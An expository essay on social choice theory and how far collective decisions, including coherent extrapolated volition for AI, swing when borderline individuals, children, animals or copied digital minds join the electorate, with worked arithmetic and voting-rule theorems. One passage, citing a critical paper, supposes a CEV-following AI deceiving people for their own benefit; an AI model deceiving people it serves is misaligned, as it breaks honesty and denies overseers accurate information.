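# How Collective Decisions Respond to Small Changes in Who Is Counted

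## Combining wishes when the membership is vague

Social choice theory studies procedures that turn the preferences of many people into one decision. Elections, juries and committees use such procedures, and so, more recently, do methods for deciding how an AI system should behave on behalf of a large public. Nearly all of the theory starts from a known list of people. A group such as "humanity" has no such list, because the word has clear cases and doubtful ones. The question here is how much a collective decision can change when the doubtful cases are added or removed.

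Suppose that eight billion people belong to humanity on every reasonable reading, and another 100 million individuals belong on only some readings, perhaps because they have altered their brains so heavily that others disagree about whether they are still human. Everyone must live with a single choice between A and B. Among the eight billion, 4.02 billion prefer A and 3.98 billion prefer B. Among the 100 million, 10 million prefer A and 90 million prefer B. A simple majority vote without the disputed group gives A a lead of 40 million. Including the group gives B a lead of 40 million, although nobody has changed their mind and the group is only one-eightieth the size of the rest.

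These numbers are deliberately close. If the eight billion had split five to three, a unanimous vote by the 100 million would not have changed the majority. A small group's effect therefore depends on its size and on how evenly everyone else divides. It also depends on the procedure, since not every procedure goes by the number of people on each side.

### Electorates, profiles and rules

The electorate is the set of individuals whose preferences go into the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* writes it as N = {1, 2, …, n}. In a choice between two options, each member i casts a vote vᵢ of 1 for one option or −1 for the other, and the list of votes ⟨v₁, v₂, …, vₙ⟩ is a profile. An aggregation rule F assigns a collective outcome to every possible profile. Majority rule, for instance, returns 1 if the sum of the votes is positive, −1 if it is negative and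 0 (a tie) if it is zero. With three or more options, a profile contains rankings or scores instead of single votes, and some rules return a lottery over the options.

The members of an electorate need not be people. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) raises the possibility of treating ethical principles as the "voters" that rank an AI system's outputs. The mathematics works for any list of voters, so it doesn't help decide who or what should be on the list.

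Candidates for membership in a vague group can be split in two. The core is everyone who counts on every reasonable reading of the membership term, and the borderline group is everyone who counts on only some of those readings. The borderline share, f, is the size of the borderline group divided by the size of the core. In the example above, f = 100 million / 8 billion = 0.0125. The swing is the difference between the outcome with the borderline group and the outcome without it, which in the example is the whole distance between A and B.

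An aggregation rule, as standardly defined, covers a fixed set of individuals, so majority rule for two people and majority rule for three are different rules. If two people vote 1 and −1, the result is a tie. If a third person joins them, that person's vote decides. Two voters have four possible profiles of votes, and each profile can result in either option or a tie, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible rules. Three voters have eight profiles, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561. The definition doesn't require the rule for two voters to be related to the rule for three. A procedure that used majority rule in groups of even size and let the oldest member decide in groups of odd size would satisfy it.

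The usual fairness conditions do not by themselves determine how a result should change when the electorate changes. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options that gives a result for every possible combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to changes of vote. Each condition applies within a single electorate. Treating all voters alike, for example, means that the result stays the same when voters trade ballots, which doesn't determine who can vote. Requiring all four conditions for electorates of every size does yield majority rule for all of them. But with three or more options, many reasonable rules remain, and they differ in how they respond to new voters.

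### What coherent extrapolated volition combines

Vague membership is not a pressing problem for a club with a register, but it becomes one when someone proposes a single decision for all of humanity. The most ambitious proposal of that kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted an AI far more capable than any person to act on what humanity would want if people could think under better conditions.

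In Yudkowsky's starting example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. Extrapolation goes much further, with the AI modeling what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster, were more the person he wishes he were, and had developed in the company of other people. The result can be far from what Fred wants today, so Yudkowsky tracks three quantities. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to present-day Fred, spread is how unpredictable the result is, and muddle is how much it contradicts itself.

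The AI then has to combine billions of such volitions. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions that are neither muddled nor spread out on the point at issue, with no strong disagreement against them. Where there is no coherence, the AI should leave matters alone. The Arbital article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that the AI should prevent destruction by a machine that turns all matter into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want to avoid it, but should not interfere with pizza toppings, because people would go on disagreeing about them.

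Coherence depends on how strong and clear preferences are, as well as on how many people hold them. Yudkowsky suggests that a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose out to a strong and clear preference of 10%. He does not apply this to membership, but it has a consequence there. If 10% can offset 60%, one person with a strong preference weighs as much as six with a weak one. At that rate, the 100 million disputed members in the opening example could offset 600 million lukewarm members of the core, so a margin that looks safe by numbers might not be.

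Nobody can calculate how large the effect would be, because CEV is not a finished aggregation rule. Two days after writing the first version of the essay, Yudkowsky added that his conditions on coherence, including a higher bar for positive action than for prevention, might not belong in the AI's starting procedure. One can still study the behaviour of rules that might fill the gap, such as votes, sums of scores or bargaining procedures.

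### Why the base is living humans

The electorate of CEV is its extrapolation base, the individuals whose idealized wishes the AI combines. Yudkowsky specifies that the base is humanity's billions "as they exist today", and he leaves it to the base to decide later whether chimpanzees should join.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons for including everyone is modesty, since the programmers of such an AI are ordinary people with no claim to a larger vote than anyone else. Another is that he did not want to give anyone a motive to fight over the starting conditions. He illustrates this with a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda programmers, who sincerely fear making a mistake, ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew writing the same kind of AI. They would like to tell him to include only Muslims, but he would never listen. The best advice they can hope he will take is to include the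 whole world, so they should do the same. Yudkowsky admits that he does not know whether several careful projects would in fact find nothing to fight over.

The Arbital entry defends the line at more length, mainly on the grounds that "the people who are still alive" is a Schelling point, an option people can converge on without negotiating because it stands out from the alternatives. Whether the idea works depends on how it handles particular groups.

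The entry gives three replies to the proposal to include other mammals. If humans would care about animals after enough reflection, their extrapolated wishes will protect animals anyway. Animals' own extrapolated wishes might be very strange, and people could regret having given them power. And since some people care about animals and others do not, those who care can use part of their own influence to protect animals. The entry concedes that the first two replies would equally well justify a project whose members extrapolated only their own wishes and left out the rest of humanity. The remaining reason for excluding animals is political, since they do not sponsor the project, give it permission or get angry at being excluded.

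The same consideration settles whether to count the dead. I. J. Good, a statistician who wrote early on about machine superintelligence, contributed to the project in a sense, and his wishes would hardly be alien. But he cannot withdraw his support. If living people think it right to include him, their extrapolated wishes can do so.

Very young children, uncontacted tribes and cryonics patients (people frozen in the hope of later revival) have no political power either, yet the entry includes them, though it counts cryonics patients only if they are retrievable. It gives other reasons for doing so: ignoring powerless living people would be worse behaviour than ignoring powerless dead ones; the living will be present in the future that the AI shapes; their relatives might take offence; and a simple boundary is easier to agree on. These reasons are sensible, but some of them support a wider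 membership than the entry proposes. Many animals alive today, for example, will also be present in the future, at least for a while.

In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky mentions infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease when arguing against an AI that would give each individual a separate wish. The extrapolated wishes of a six-month-old, taken alone, might not include growing up into a human adult. The difficulty is establishing what such people want, and he does not propose removing them from the base.

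A reader commenting beneath the Arbital entry disputes the claim that the line stands out. One person may want equal weight for every living human, another may want it for every human who ever lived, a rich person may want weight in proportion to present influence, and a parent of many children may want weight for future generations. The commenter adds that the natural way to avoid conflict is to give each party enough influence that it has no incentive to defect, and that equal weights would take influence from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved. This seems right about weights, but it applies less to the more modest claim that people who have already accepted equal weights can settle on a simple boundary more easily than a complicated one.

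It is also unclear exactly who counts as a member. Whether a cryonics patient can be revived depends on medicine that does not yet exist, and people disagree about whether to count embryos and patients who have permanently lost consciousness. Human enhancement and merging with machines would add more doubtful cases, because a person can take on genetic changes, implants or artificial brain tissue gradually, with no single step at which they stop being human. People at many stages could be alive at once, and observers who agree about both ends of the range could still disagree about the middle.

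The philosopher Adrià Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, objects to counting only humans. He compares standard CEV with two imaginary versions, one that extrapolates only men and one that extrapolates only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Most people would reject both, even though men or the executive might on reflection care about everyone else, because the risk that they would not is too great. Moret thinks the risk is greater still for animals and digital minds, and he cites factory farming as evidence of how humans treat beings outside their circle. His argument is serious, but it concerns a huge change in the electorate. The borderline cases above are a small group compared with the core, so a rule might handle them well and still give a drastically different result when every sentient animal is admitted.

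### Standing, measurement and aggregation

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risk, divides the design of any AI that follows society's views into three parts. Standing is the membership question of who or what belongs to the group, measurement is how the designers find out what each member values, and aggregation is how they combine the members' values into one.

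Standing, measurement and aggregation can each change the result a great deal. On standing, Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15 and that young people differ from their elders on some moral questions, so excluding children would leave out many people and skew the result. On measurement, he cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future compared with the present, in which annual discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity. On aggregation, he recalls Condorcet's paradox, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. He adds that if two people disagree and their convictions allow no trade-offs, a rule that weighs strength of feeling would have to balance one infinite quantity against another.

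Baum's main thesis is that designers must settle standing, measurement and aggregation before the process starts. A process can later reconsider its own membership, but the initial members decide how. For example, women in the United States gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) takes up this point and grants that social choice seems unable to settle these deeper questions with its own methods.

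Baum discusses standing and aggregation in turn, but his examples show that they interact. Copies of an AI could outnumber humanity if each copy had standing, but he writes that whether they would control the decision depends on the details of measurement and aggregation. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a real example. Tay learned from the Twitter users who wrote to it, and because every message counted, a vocal minority taught it obscenities. Baum thinks that one vote per individual might have led to a better result. That rule would have changed the minority's influence without excluding anyone.

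Here we leave open the moral question of who ought to count. We consider how much the outcome changes with who is counted, and whether designers can choose a rule that makes the outcome depend less on this. The size of the effect depends on the rule and on people's preferences, and one can often work it out without deciding who ought to count. If the effect is small, a mistake about whom to include does less practical harm, though someone wrongly left out may have a complaint even if the decision would have been the same.

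AI developers already have to choose a rule for combining many people's judgments, because they use those judgments to train models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this work, describes conditions under which existing methods provably violate desirable properties of aggregation, and points to many alternatives.

Another way to make membership matter less is to exclude some questions from the aggregation. *Position* (2026), a paper critical of CEV, proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that an AI would respect whatever an idealized humanity wanted. For example, an AI that followed CEV would deceive people for their benefit if it concluded that idealized humanity approved, while an AI with the floor would not. The swing is zero on questions the floor settles, because no electorate has a say over them. However, somebody has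 to choose the floor. On questions above it, the paper defers to pluralism, so it again matters whose views the AI takes into account.

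## The arithmetic of a small change in membership

Fixed commitments can take some questions away from the electorate. For the remaining questions, adding or removing one person would ideally never change the outcome. A short proof shows that a deterministic rule can guarantee this only if it gives the same outcome for every electorate.

### One member at a time

A deterministic rule always returns the same outcome for the same members with the same preferences. Suppose such a rule selects A for one electorate and B for another. We can turn the first electorate into the second by adding, one at a time, the people who belong only to the second, and then removing, one at a time, the people who belong only to the first. Adding before removing ensures that the electorate is never empty. The outcome starts as A and ends as B, so there must be a first step at which it stops being A. That step adds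 or removes only one person, so that person's arrival or departure changed the outcome.

The proof assumes only that the rule is deterministic and gives a result for every electorate in the chain, so it covers majority rule, sums of scores and any other rule that meets these conditions. A rule avoids the change only if it returns the same outcome throughout the chain, either because the outcome does not depend on the members or because they agree so broadly that no addition or removal changes it.

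In the example of the 100 million disputed members, A leads by 40 million votes among the core. If the 90 million supporters of B join first, the 40 millionth produces a tie and the next one elects B. If the 10 million supporters of A join first, B needs 50,000,001 of its supporters to win. Every order of arrival contains a decisive person, but who that person is depends on the order.

A similar result holds for ballots. The margin of victory is the smallest number of voters who could change the winner by voting differently. Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, notes that this number is one in some situation unless the rule always picks the same winner. The chain proves this too, if one changes ballots one at a time instead of members. Xia also quotes Condorcet's 1785 comment that each voter has very little influence in an election with many voters. Both can be true, because situations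 in which one voter can change the winner may exist but be rare. How rare they are depends on how often near-ties occur.

Many electorates in the chain fit no sensible definition of "humanity", since no one would include 40 million heavily altered people and leave out 60 million others just like them. But the same problem arises with more sensible definitions. Suppose that people are ordered by the share of their brain tissue that is artificial, and that each precise definition of "human" sets a limit on that share. If no two people have exactly the same share, raising the limit gradually admits them one at a time. If the strictest reasonable limit leads to A and the most generous leads to B, then somewhere between them are two almost identical limits, one leading to A and the other to B. Nothing in the meaning of "human" could justify choosing one of those limits over the other.

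The proof shows that a change happens, but not how large it is. If the members set a tax rate by averaging their preferred rates, the change is spread over eight billion people, and each step can be tiny. A choice between A and B has no intermediate options, so the whole change happens at a single step. Using a lottery can spread the change over more steps, as can taking the median when the options lie along a line.

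### When a small group changes the winner

Additive rules allow an exact answer to the question of when a borderline group changes the outcome. Let each member give every option a score from 0 to 1, and let the option with the highest total win. The core has n members, and on average they score A higher than B by d. The borderline group has f × n members, and on average they score B higher than A by e. A's lead over B in the combined electorate is then

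n × d − f × n × e = n × (d − f × e).

Once d, f and e are known, the result does not depend on the number of people in the core. A wins if d is greater than f × e, B wins if f × e is greater than d, and they tie if d equals f × e. Since e cannot exceed 1, a group whose share f is smaller than the core's margin d cannot change the winner, whatever its members want.

Majority rule is the special case in which everyone gives one option a score of 1 and the other a score of 0. In the example with 100 million disputed members, d = 0.005, f = 0.0125 and e = 0.8. The product f × e is 0.01, which is greater than d, and the outcome flips.

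Suppose members give each option a graded score. The 8 billion core members average 0.505 for A and 0.500 for B, and the 80 million borderline members average 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B.

| Points, in billions | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 4.040 | 4.000 |
| Borderline group | 0.008 | 0.072 |
| Everyone | 4.048 | 4.072 |

B wins by 24 million points, although the core makes up 99% of the electorate and prefers A on average. The flip condition gives the same result, since f × e = 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, which is greater than d = 0.005. With these preferences, B overtakes A once the group has more than 50 million members. If the group has 80 million members, its average preference for B must be more than 0.5 for B to win.

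### What the core loses

When B replaces A, the core's average score falls from 0.505 to 0.500. This loss of 0.005 is d, the core's margin. The flip happens only if d is less than f × e, so the core's average loss from a flip is always below f × e, which is 0.008 in the example. Even if the borderline members exaggerate their preferences, e cannot exceed 1, so the loss cannot exceed f, which is 0.01.

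The same reasoning works for any number of options, because an additive rule compares each pair separately. A borderline group can make an option win only if the core's average score for it is within f of its average score for its favourite. A group one-hundredth the size of the core can therefore influence the choice only among options that the core rates within 0.01 of its best. The core could give nearly equal average scores to a future of dense cities and a future in which most people leave Earth, so a small group could change the outcome completely while barely lowering the core's average score.

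The borderline members have much more at stake. In the example, each of them loses 0.8 points on average if the rule leaves them out and A wins. Their total loss is 64 million points, compared with the 40 million that the core loses if the borderline members take part.

A small average loss can also include heavy losses for some members of the core. An average loss of 0.005 could mean that everyone's score falls by 0.005, or that 40 million of eight billion people fall from their best option to their worst while everyone else is indifferent. The total would be the same whether B killed those 40 million or mildly annoyed all eight billion. This is an objection to adding up scores at all, since a slightly different core might choose B without any help from newcomers. But the limit on the average loss still does not protect any particular member.

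The limit also depends on what the scores measure. Under plurality voting, each member gives one point, only to a favourite. Suppose that 33.6% of the core favours A, 33.4% favours B and 33.0% favours C, and that the supporters of A and C all rank B last. A borderline group with f = 0.01 that unanimously favours B makes B the winner. The core's average score for B is only 0.002 below its average for A, yet B is the worst option for two-thirds of the core. The Borda rule scores every place in a ranking. With three options, a first place is worth 1, a second place 0.5 and a last place 0. If B's supporters rank A second, the core's average is 0.668 for A and 0.334 for B, and the same small group could not make B win.

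### Putting everyone on one scale

So far every score has been between 0 and 1, and much of the argument depends on that restriction. The usual way to measure the strength of a person's preferences is to ask about gambles. Suppose someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. For that person, B lies 70% of the way up from C to A. These numbers, called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, compare the gaps between one person's options. But they have no natural unit, so multiplying all of a person's numbers by a million leaves the choices they describe unchanged.

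An additive rule that used the raw numbers would put no limit on e, and so no limit on the core's loss. If the core of eight billion preferred A by an average of 0.5, one newcomer who favoured B by more than four billion would change the outcome to B. Some newcomers might deserve such weight. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses digital minds with "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence". If interests of that strength are possible, then capping everyone's scores at 1 is a moral decision as well as a choice of units.

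A well-known theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows why it is natural to add such numbers, but it doesn't determine their units. Börgers and Choo explain in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (2017) that Harsanyi assumed society's preferences over lotteries obey the same consistency axioms as an individual's, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which may depend on everyone's preferences. A planner could, for instance, give extra weight to a person whose preferences are very unlike those of others, to protect minorities. With weights of that kind, a newcomer could change the weights of existing members, and the flip condition would no longer hold.

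Relative utilitarianism closes this gap. It rescales each person's utilities so that the worst option on the list gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds them with equal weights. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no rule for ranking three or more options can satisfy a short list of fairness conditions. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weakened those conditions, mainly by dropping the requirement that society ignore the strength of people's preferences, and found that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened set.

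The economist Amrita Dhillon had already derived the same rule in Dhillon (1995), *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*. Her main axiom is that if a population is split in two and each part's collective ranking places one lottery at least as high as another, the whole population's ranking must do so too. Given at least four people, at least four options and enough variety in preferences, it follows that a person's weight can depend only on that person's own preferences. Two further axioms, one of which is that everyone counts alike, fix the weight as the inverse of the difference between the person's highest and lowest utility.

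Dhillon also proves that a group's collective ranking is the one society would have if everyone outside the group were indifferent among all the options. Leaving someone out therefore has the same effect as counting them as indifferent. Under relative utilitarianism, a newcomer adds one set of scores between 0 and 1 and leaves everyone else's scores unchanged, as the flip condition requires.

The case for this being the only acceptable rule is less secure. Börgers and Choo report errors in both the statement and the proof of the main theorem of a later version of Dhillon's paper, and they don't know whether anyone can repair them. Their own proof starts from a simpler axiom, that the trade-off between two people's interests depends only on the preferences of those two. The proof requires more than six times as many options as people, which for a core of eight billion means over 48 billion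 options. They say the requirement is there for purely mathematical reasons. The rule itself and the arithmetic above work for any number of options.

### What rescaling does not fix

Rescaling makes scores depend on the list of options, which can cause trouble if new members bring new options. Suppose 4.4 billion members of the core give A 1 and B 0, and 3.6 billion do the reverse, so A wins. A few newcomers then join, and the list now includes an option C, which A's supporters consider far worse than B. Their score for C is 0, and their score for B rises to 0.6. B's supporters still put A last, so their scores for A and B don't change. B's total is now 3.6 + 0.6 × 4.4 = 6.24 billion, against 4.4 billion for A. B wins, although nobody in the core has changed their mind and the newcomers' own scores are negligible. On the original scale, the switch from A to B lowers the core's average score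 by 0.1, far more than f.

One of Dhillon's axioms rules out this effect when the new option is redundant, meaning that everyone regards it as equivalent to some lottery over the old ones. An option worse than all the old ones isn't redundant, so the flip condition and the limit on the core's loss hold only for a fixed list of options.

A terrible option can also push the rescaled scores of all the others close together. In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky considers a case in which Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, compared with nothing. He is discussing a bargaining procedure, but the example also applies to sums of scores. If Hell is −100, nothing is 0 and Heaven is 1, rescaling turns them into 0, 0.9901 and 1, so the core prefers Heaven to nothing by only 0.0099. Suppose a borderline group with f = 0.01 has nothing as its best option and Heaven as its worst.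 Then f × e is 0.01, slightly more than 0.0099, and the core no longer gets Heaven.

The core's loss stays within the promised limit of 0.01, but it equals everything the core stood to gain above nothing. Hell cannot win, because the core scores it a full point below its favourite. So when the list includes an extreme enough worst case, a small group can take away the core's benefits, even though it can't bring about the worst case.

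Preferences may also have no strengths to rescale. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) raises this possibility for moral preferences, which would be part of what CEV combines. He observes that it makes sense to say that curing Ron's chronic headaches would improve his life more than a bigger television would, but that it would be strange to say that Ron should give to Oxfam rather than Greenpeace because it would make a bigger difference to his moral satisfaction. If idealized people only rank outcomes as morally better or worse, their preferences don't contain the information needed to build scores between 0 and 1.

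Borda points would still turn their rankings into numbers to which the flip condition applies, but the limit on the core's loss would then be measured in places on a ranking. Adler considers a stricter approach, in which idealized people might hold any rankings and the comparison of two options may depend only on how people rank those two. Adding a few other mild conditions leaves a single rule, under which one option is at least as good as another only if everyone considers it so. One newcomer who disagrees with the rest can then make A and B incomparable, but cannot make B better than A. Adler concedes that the rule may leave too many options incomparable, and that this could be a reason to relax the condition about pairs.

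### Small changes in a definition and large changes in numbers

The size of the swing depends on f and e, and neither measures how much a definition has changed. A slight rewording can admit a billion individuals, while a deep philosophical question may affect only a few. The table shows how much groups of different sizes could swing the result for a core of eight billion.

| Size of the group | f | Preference e needed to overturn a core margin of 0.005 | Largest core margin it could overturn |
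|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 0.0001 | impossible | just under 0.0001 |
| 80 million | 0.01 | more than 0.5 | just under 0.01 |
| 800 million | 0.1 | more than 0.05 | just under 0.1 |
| 8 billion | 1 | more than 0.005 | any short of unanimity at full strength |
| 80 billion | 10 | more than 0.0005 | any |

Cryonics patients are in the upper part of the table. Their status is hard to settle, but there are so few of them that the answer would hardly ever affect a sum of scores. A minimum age is much simpler to settle and could have a far larger effect. If about a quarter of the world's population is under 15, as Baum notes, children are one-third as numerous as everyone else, and f is 0.33. A margin of 0.005 among people aged 15 and over would be reversed if the children preferred the other option by an average of just over 0.015.

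Adding many people has no effect if their preferences are distributed like the core's. Even doubling the electorate this way leaves every average unchanged. The difference e is also a net figure, so a group matters when it is large and its members mostly favor the same option. A large group divided evenly between A and B contributes nothing, however strongly its members feel.

Other animals might well be both. The Arbital entry illustrates how strange their wishes might be with an example in which the volitions of other animals outvote those of humans and choose a world where today's animals become "God-Emperors" and rule over suffering animals of other kinds. This outcome is speculative, but if the animals outnumbered humans by ten to one, an average animal preference of just over 0.1 would outweigh even a unanimous opposing human preference at full strength. When f is above 1, the limit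 on the core's loss exceeds the whole scale, so it doesn't rule out any possible loss.

Digital minds could change the number of members without any change in the definition of membership. Suppose that a single digital mind and each of its copies count as members. If their number doubles each round and all prefer B at full strength, they overturn a margin of 0.005 in a core of eight billion after 26 rounds, when there are 67 million of them, and outnumber the core after 33. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman write in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that once it becomes possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

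Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. They still allow that there may be practical reasons to limit the political power of copies that someone mass-produced illegally, because giving them full power would reward the copying. A definition that admits the first digital mind, who may have an excellent claim to membership, therefore needs some provision for the copies.

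### Partial weights

One way to limit the power of copies is to count each at less than full weight. This also seems natural for borderline cases of humanity, where someone whose membership is doubtful could have, say, half a vote. If every member of the borderline group has weight w, between 0 and 1, the group's effective share is w × f, and the outcome flips when w × f × e exceeds d.

Partial weights move the jump in the outcome but do not remove it. In the example with 80 million borderline members, the outcome changes when w passes 0.005 / 0.008 = 0.625, so A wins at a weight of 0.62 and B wins at 0.63. People who agree that borderline members should have roughly three-fifths of a vote might still disagree over which of those two figures to use, and they would have no better way to settle this than they had for the original question of who is human.

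The jump remains because the winner can change abruptly even when the totals change smoothly. Börgers and Choo give an example in which membership stays fixed and only the scores change. For a small number ε, one person scores three options 1, 0.5 + ε and 0, and another scores them 0, 0.5 − 0.5ε and 1. The first and third options each total 1, and the middle option totals 1 + 0.5ε. The middle option wins if ε is one millionth, ties if ε is zero and comes last if ε is minus one millionth.

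Partial weights reduce how much the core can lose. Its average loss is below w × f × e, so at half weight the core could lose at most 0.004 to the 80 million. Partial weights also make an individual's gradual change less abrupt, since the weight of someone who slowly replaces brain tissue with implants could fall a little at a time. They are weak against copying, because the number of copies can grow while the weight stays fixed. If each copy in the example above had half the weight, one more round of doubling would give the same result.

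## What the axioms for changing electorates guarantee

When a rule adds up voters' scores, the effect of a new voter is predictable, because the newcomer adds points without changing anyone else's. Other rules can respond in stranger ways, so theorists have proposed axioms that relate a rule's result for one electorate to its results for others. Four of these axioms matter when it is unclear who belongs to the electorate, and few rules satisfy all four.

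### Four conditions

Reinforcement means that if two separate electorates choose the same option, their union chooses it too. If A beats B by 60 points to 50 in one district and by 30 to 20 in another, A wins the combined electorate by 90 to 70. For rules that report ties, the winners in the union must be exactly the options that win in both electorates, if there are any. A rule that replaces A with B only when B leads by more than ten votes fails this condition. If B leads by eight votes in each of two districts, each district keeps A, but the combined electorate switches to B.

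Homogeneity means that copying the whole electorate does not change the result. The procedure mentioned earlier, which uses majority rule in groups of even size and lets the oldest member decide in groups of odd size, violates it. If the oldest of three members wants A and the other two want B, the result is A. Double the electorate and B wins by four votes to two. For rules that treat all members alike, homogeneity follows from reinforcement, since a copy of an electorate chooses whatever the original chose, and the two combined must then choose it too. Such a rule responds only to proportions, so it gives the same answer for a core of eight billion and a borderline group of 100 million as for a core of 8,000 and a borderline group of 100 with the same mix of preferences.

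Continuity means that if any electorate is copied enough times, adding a fixed group of newcomers can't make an option win or tie for first unless it already did so in the original electorate. Plurality voting meets this condition. For example, if A leads B by one vote among 1,000,001 members, ten newcomers who favour B change the winner to B. With eleven copies of the electorate, A leads by eleven votes and still wins after the same ten join.

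A rule that uses plurality and breaks ties by Borda points is not continuous. For example, an electorate of two might have the rankings ABC (A first, B second, C last) and BCA. A and B have one first place each, and B wins on Borda points by 1.5 to 1. B still wins if this electorate is copied a billion times, but adding a single member who ranks A first makes A the winner.

The participation axiom requires that no one get an outcome they like less by joining the electorate than by staying out. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams pointed out in 1983 that the single transferable vote violates it, and they called the failure the no-show paradox. When there is one winner to elect, the rule eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes its ballots to the next choice. Suppose 3.4 billion members rank ABC, 1.4 billion BAC, 1.0 billion BCA and 2.2 billion CBA. C is eliminated, its ballots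 pass to B, and B beats A by 4.6 billion to 3.4 billion. Now add 300 million people who rank CBA. C has 2.5 billion first places and B only 2.4 billion, so B is eliminated instead, and A beats C by 4.8 billion to 3.5 billion. By joining, the newcomers have changed the winner from their second choice to their last.

### The theorem of Smith and Young

An anonymous rule treats all members alike, and a neutral rule treats all options alike. John H. Smith (1973) and H. Peyton Young (1975) showed that, among anonymous and neutral rules that take rankings as input, those that satisfy both reinforcement and continuity are exactly the scoring rules. A scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking and chooses the option with the highest total. Smith's result covers rules that put all the options in order, and Young's covers rules that pick winners. *Characterizations of scoring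 methods for preference aggregation* (Chebotarev and Shamis, 1997) includes both in a survey of more than forty such theorems. Without continuity, the rules that satisfy reinforcement are scoring rules that may use further scoring rules to settle ties, like the mixture of plurality and Borda above.

Scoring rules satisfy reinforcement because each option's scores add up across electorates. Surprisingly, no other rules satisfy it. The idea of the proof is geometric and can be shown with three options.

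There are six possible rankings of A, B and C, so under an anonymous rule an electorate is fully described by six numbers, which count the members holding each ranking. Merging two electorates adds their lists of numbers, and copying an electorate multiplies its list. Each list is a point in six-dimensional space. If two points are in the region where A wins, alone or tied, then by reinforcement so is their sum, and by homogeneity so is any average of them. Because the region contains every average of its points, it is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. The regions for B and C are convex for the same reason.

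Two of these regions can overlap only along their edges, unless the rule ties every option in every electorate. Suppose A and B tie at a point P, and A alone wins at a point Q. By reinforcement, A alone wins when any number of copies of P are combined with Q. With enough copies, the proportions of the mixture come arbitrarily close to those of P, so every tie has points right beside it where the tie is broken. Two convex regions that meet only at their edges can always be separated by a flat surface, called a hyperplane. This means that every ranking has a fixed weight for or against A relative to B, and A can beat B only if the weights of all the ballots add up to zero or more.

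Neutrality then determines the form of the weights. Exchanging the names of A and B must exchange their regions, so if the ranking ABC has weight x, BAC must have −x. Likewise, ACB has some weight y and BCA has −y, and CAB has some weight z and CBA has −z. Suppose three members have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Each option is first, second and last once, and the three are interchangeable, so they must all tie. The weights of the three rankings therefore add up to zero, which gives x − y + z = 0, or y = x + z. If first place earns x + z points, second z and last 0, the weight of every ballot equals A's points minus B's points on that ballot. The same points work for the other pairs of options, so the winner is an option with the highest total. Continuity ensures that all options tied for the highest total count as winners. The proof for more options is longer but uses the same ideas.

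The theorem doesn't restrict how many points each place earns, so even a rule that gives the most points for last place qualifies. Rules whose points never rise from one place to the next one down satisfy participation if a fixed order of the options settles ties. A newcomer gives at least as many points to an option they rank higher as to one they rank lower, so adding their vote can't move the lower option ahead of the higher one. The winner can therefore change from X to Y only if the newcomer prefers Y.

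In *Variable-population voting rules*, Pivato (2013) lets a ballot be any signal, not only a ranking, so it can be a set of scores between 0 and 1 like those used above. He assumes no particular structure on the options. He finds that reinforcement holds exactly for what he calls balance rules, a family that includes the scoring rules, and that reinforcement and a form of neutrality together hold exactly for scoring rules. The scores may be any quantities that one can add and compare, including pairs of numbers in which the second number only breaks ties in the first, such as plurality points followed by Borda points. Allowing such pairs is how the theorem can do without continuity.

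### Majorities and reinforcement

Pairwise majority voting gives every ballot the same weight when comparing A with B, so x, y and z are all 1. These weights don't satisfy y = x + z, and the result is Condorcet's paradox, in which three members who rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB produce majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A.

Therefore no scoring rule can be a Condorcet rule, which always elects the option that beats every other in pairwise majority votes, if there is one. Five ballots prove this: two ABC, one BAC, one BCA and one CAB. A beats both B and C by three votes to two. But A and B each have two first places, two second places and one last place, so every scoring rule gives them the same total. Condorcet found a conflict in 1785 with 81 voters: 30 ABC, 29 BAC, 10 CAB, 10 BCA, one ACB and one CBA. A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and C by 60 to 21. A and B are each in the top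 two places on 70 ballots, but B has 39 first places to A's 31, so any scoring rule that gives more points for first place than for second ranks B above A.

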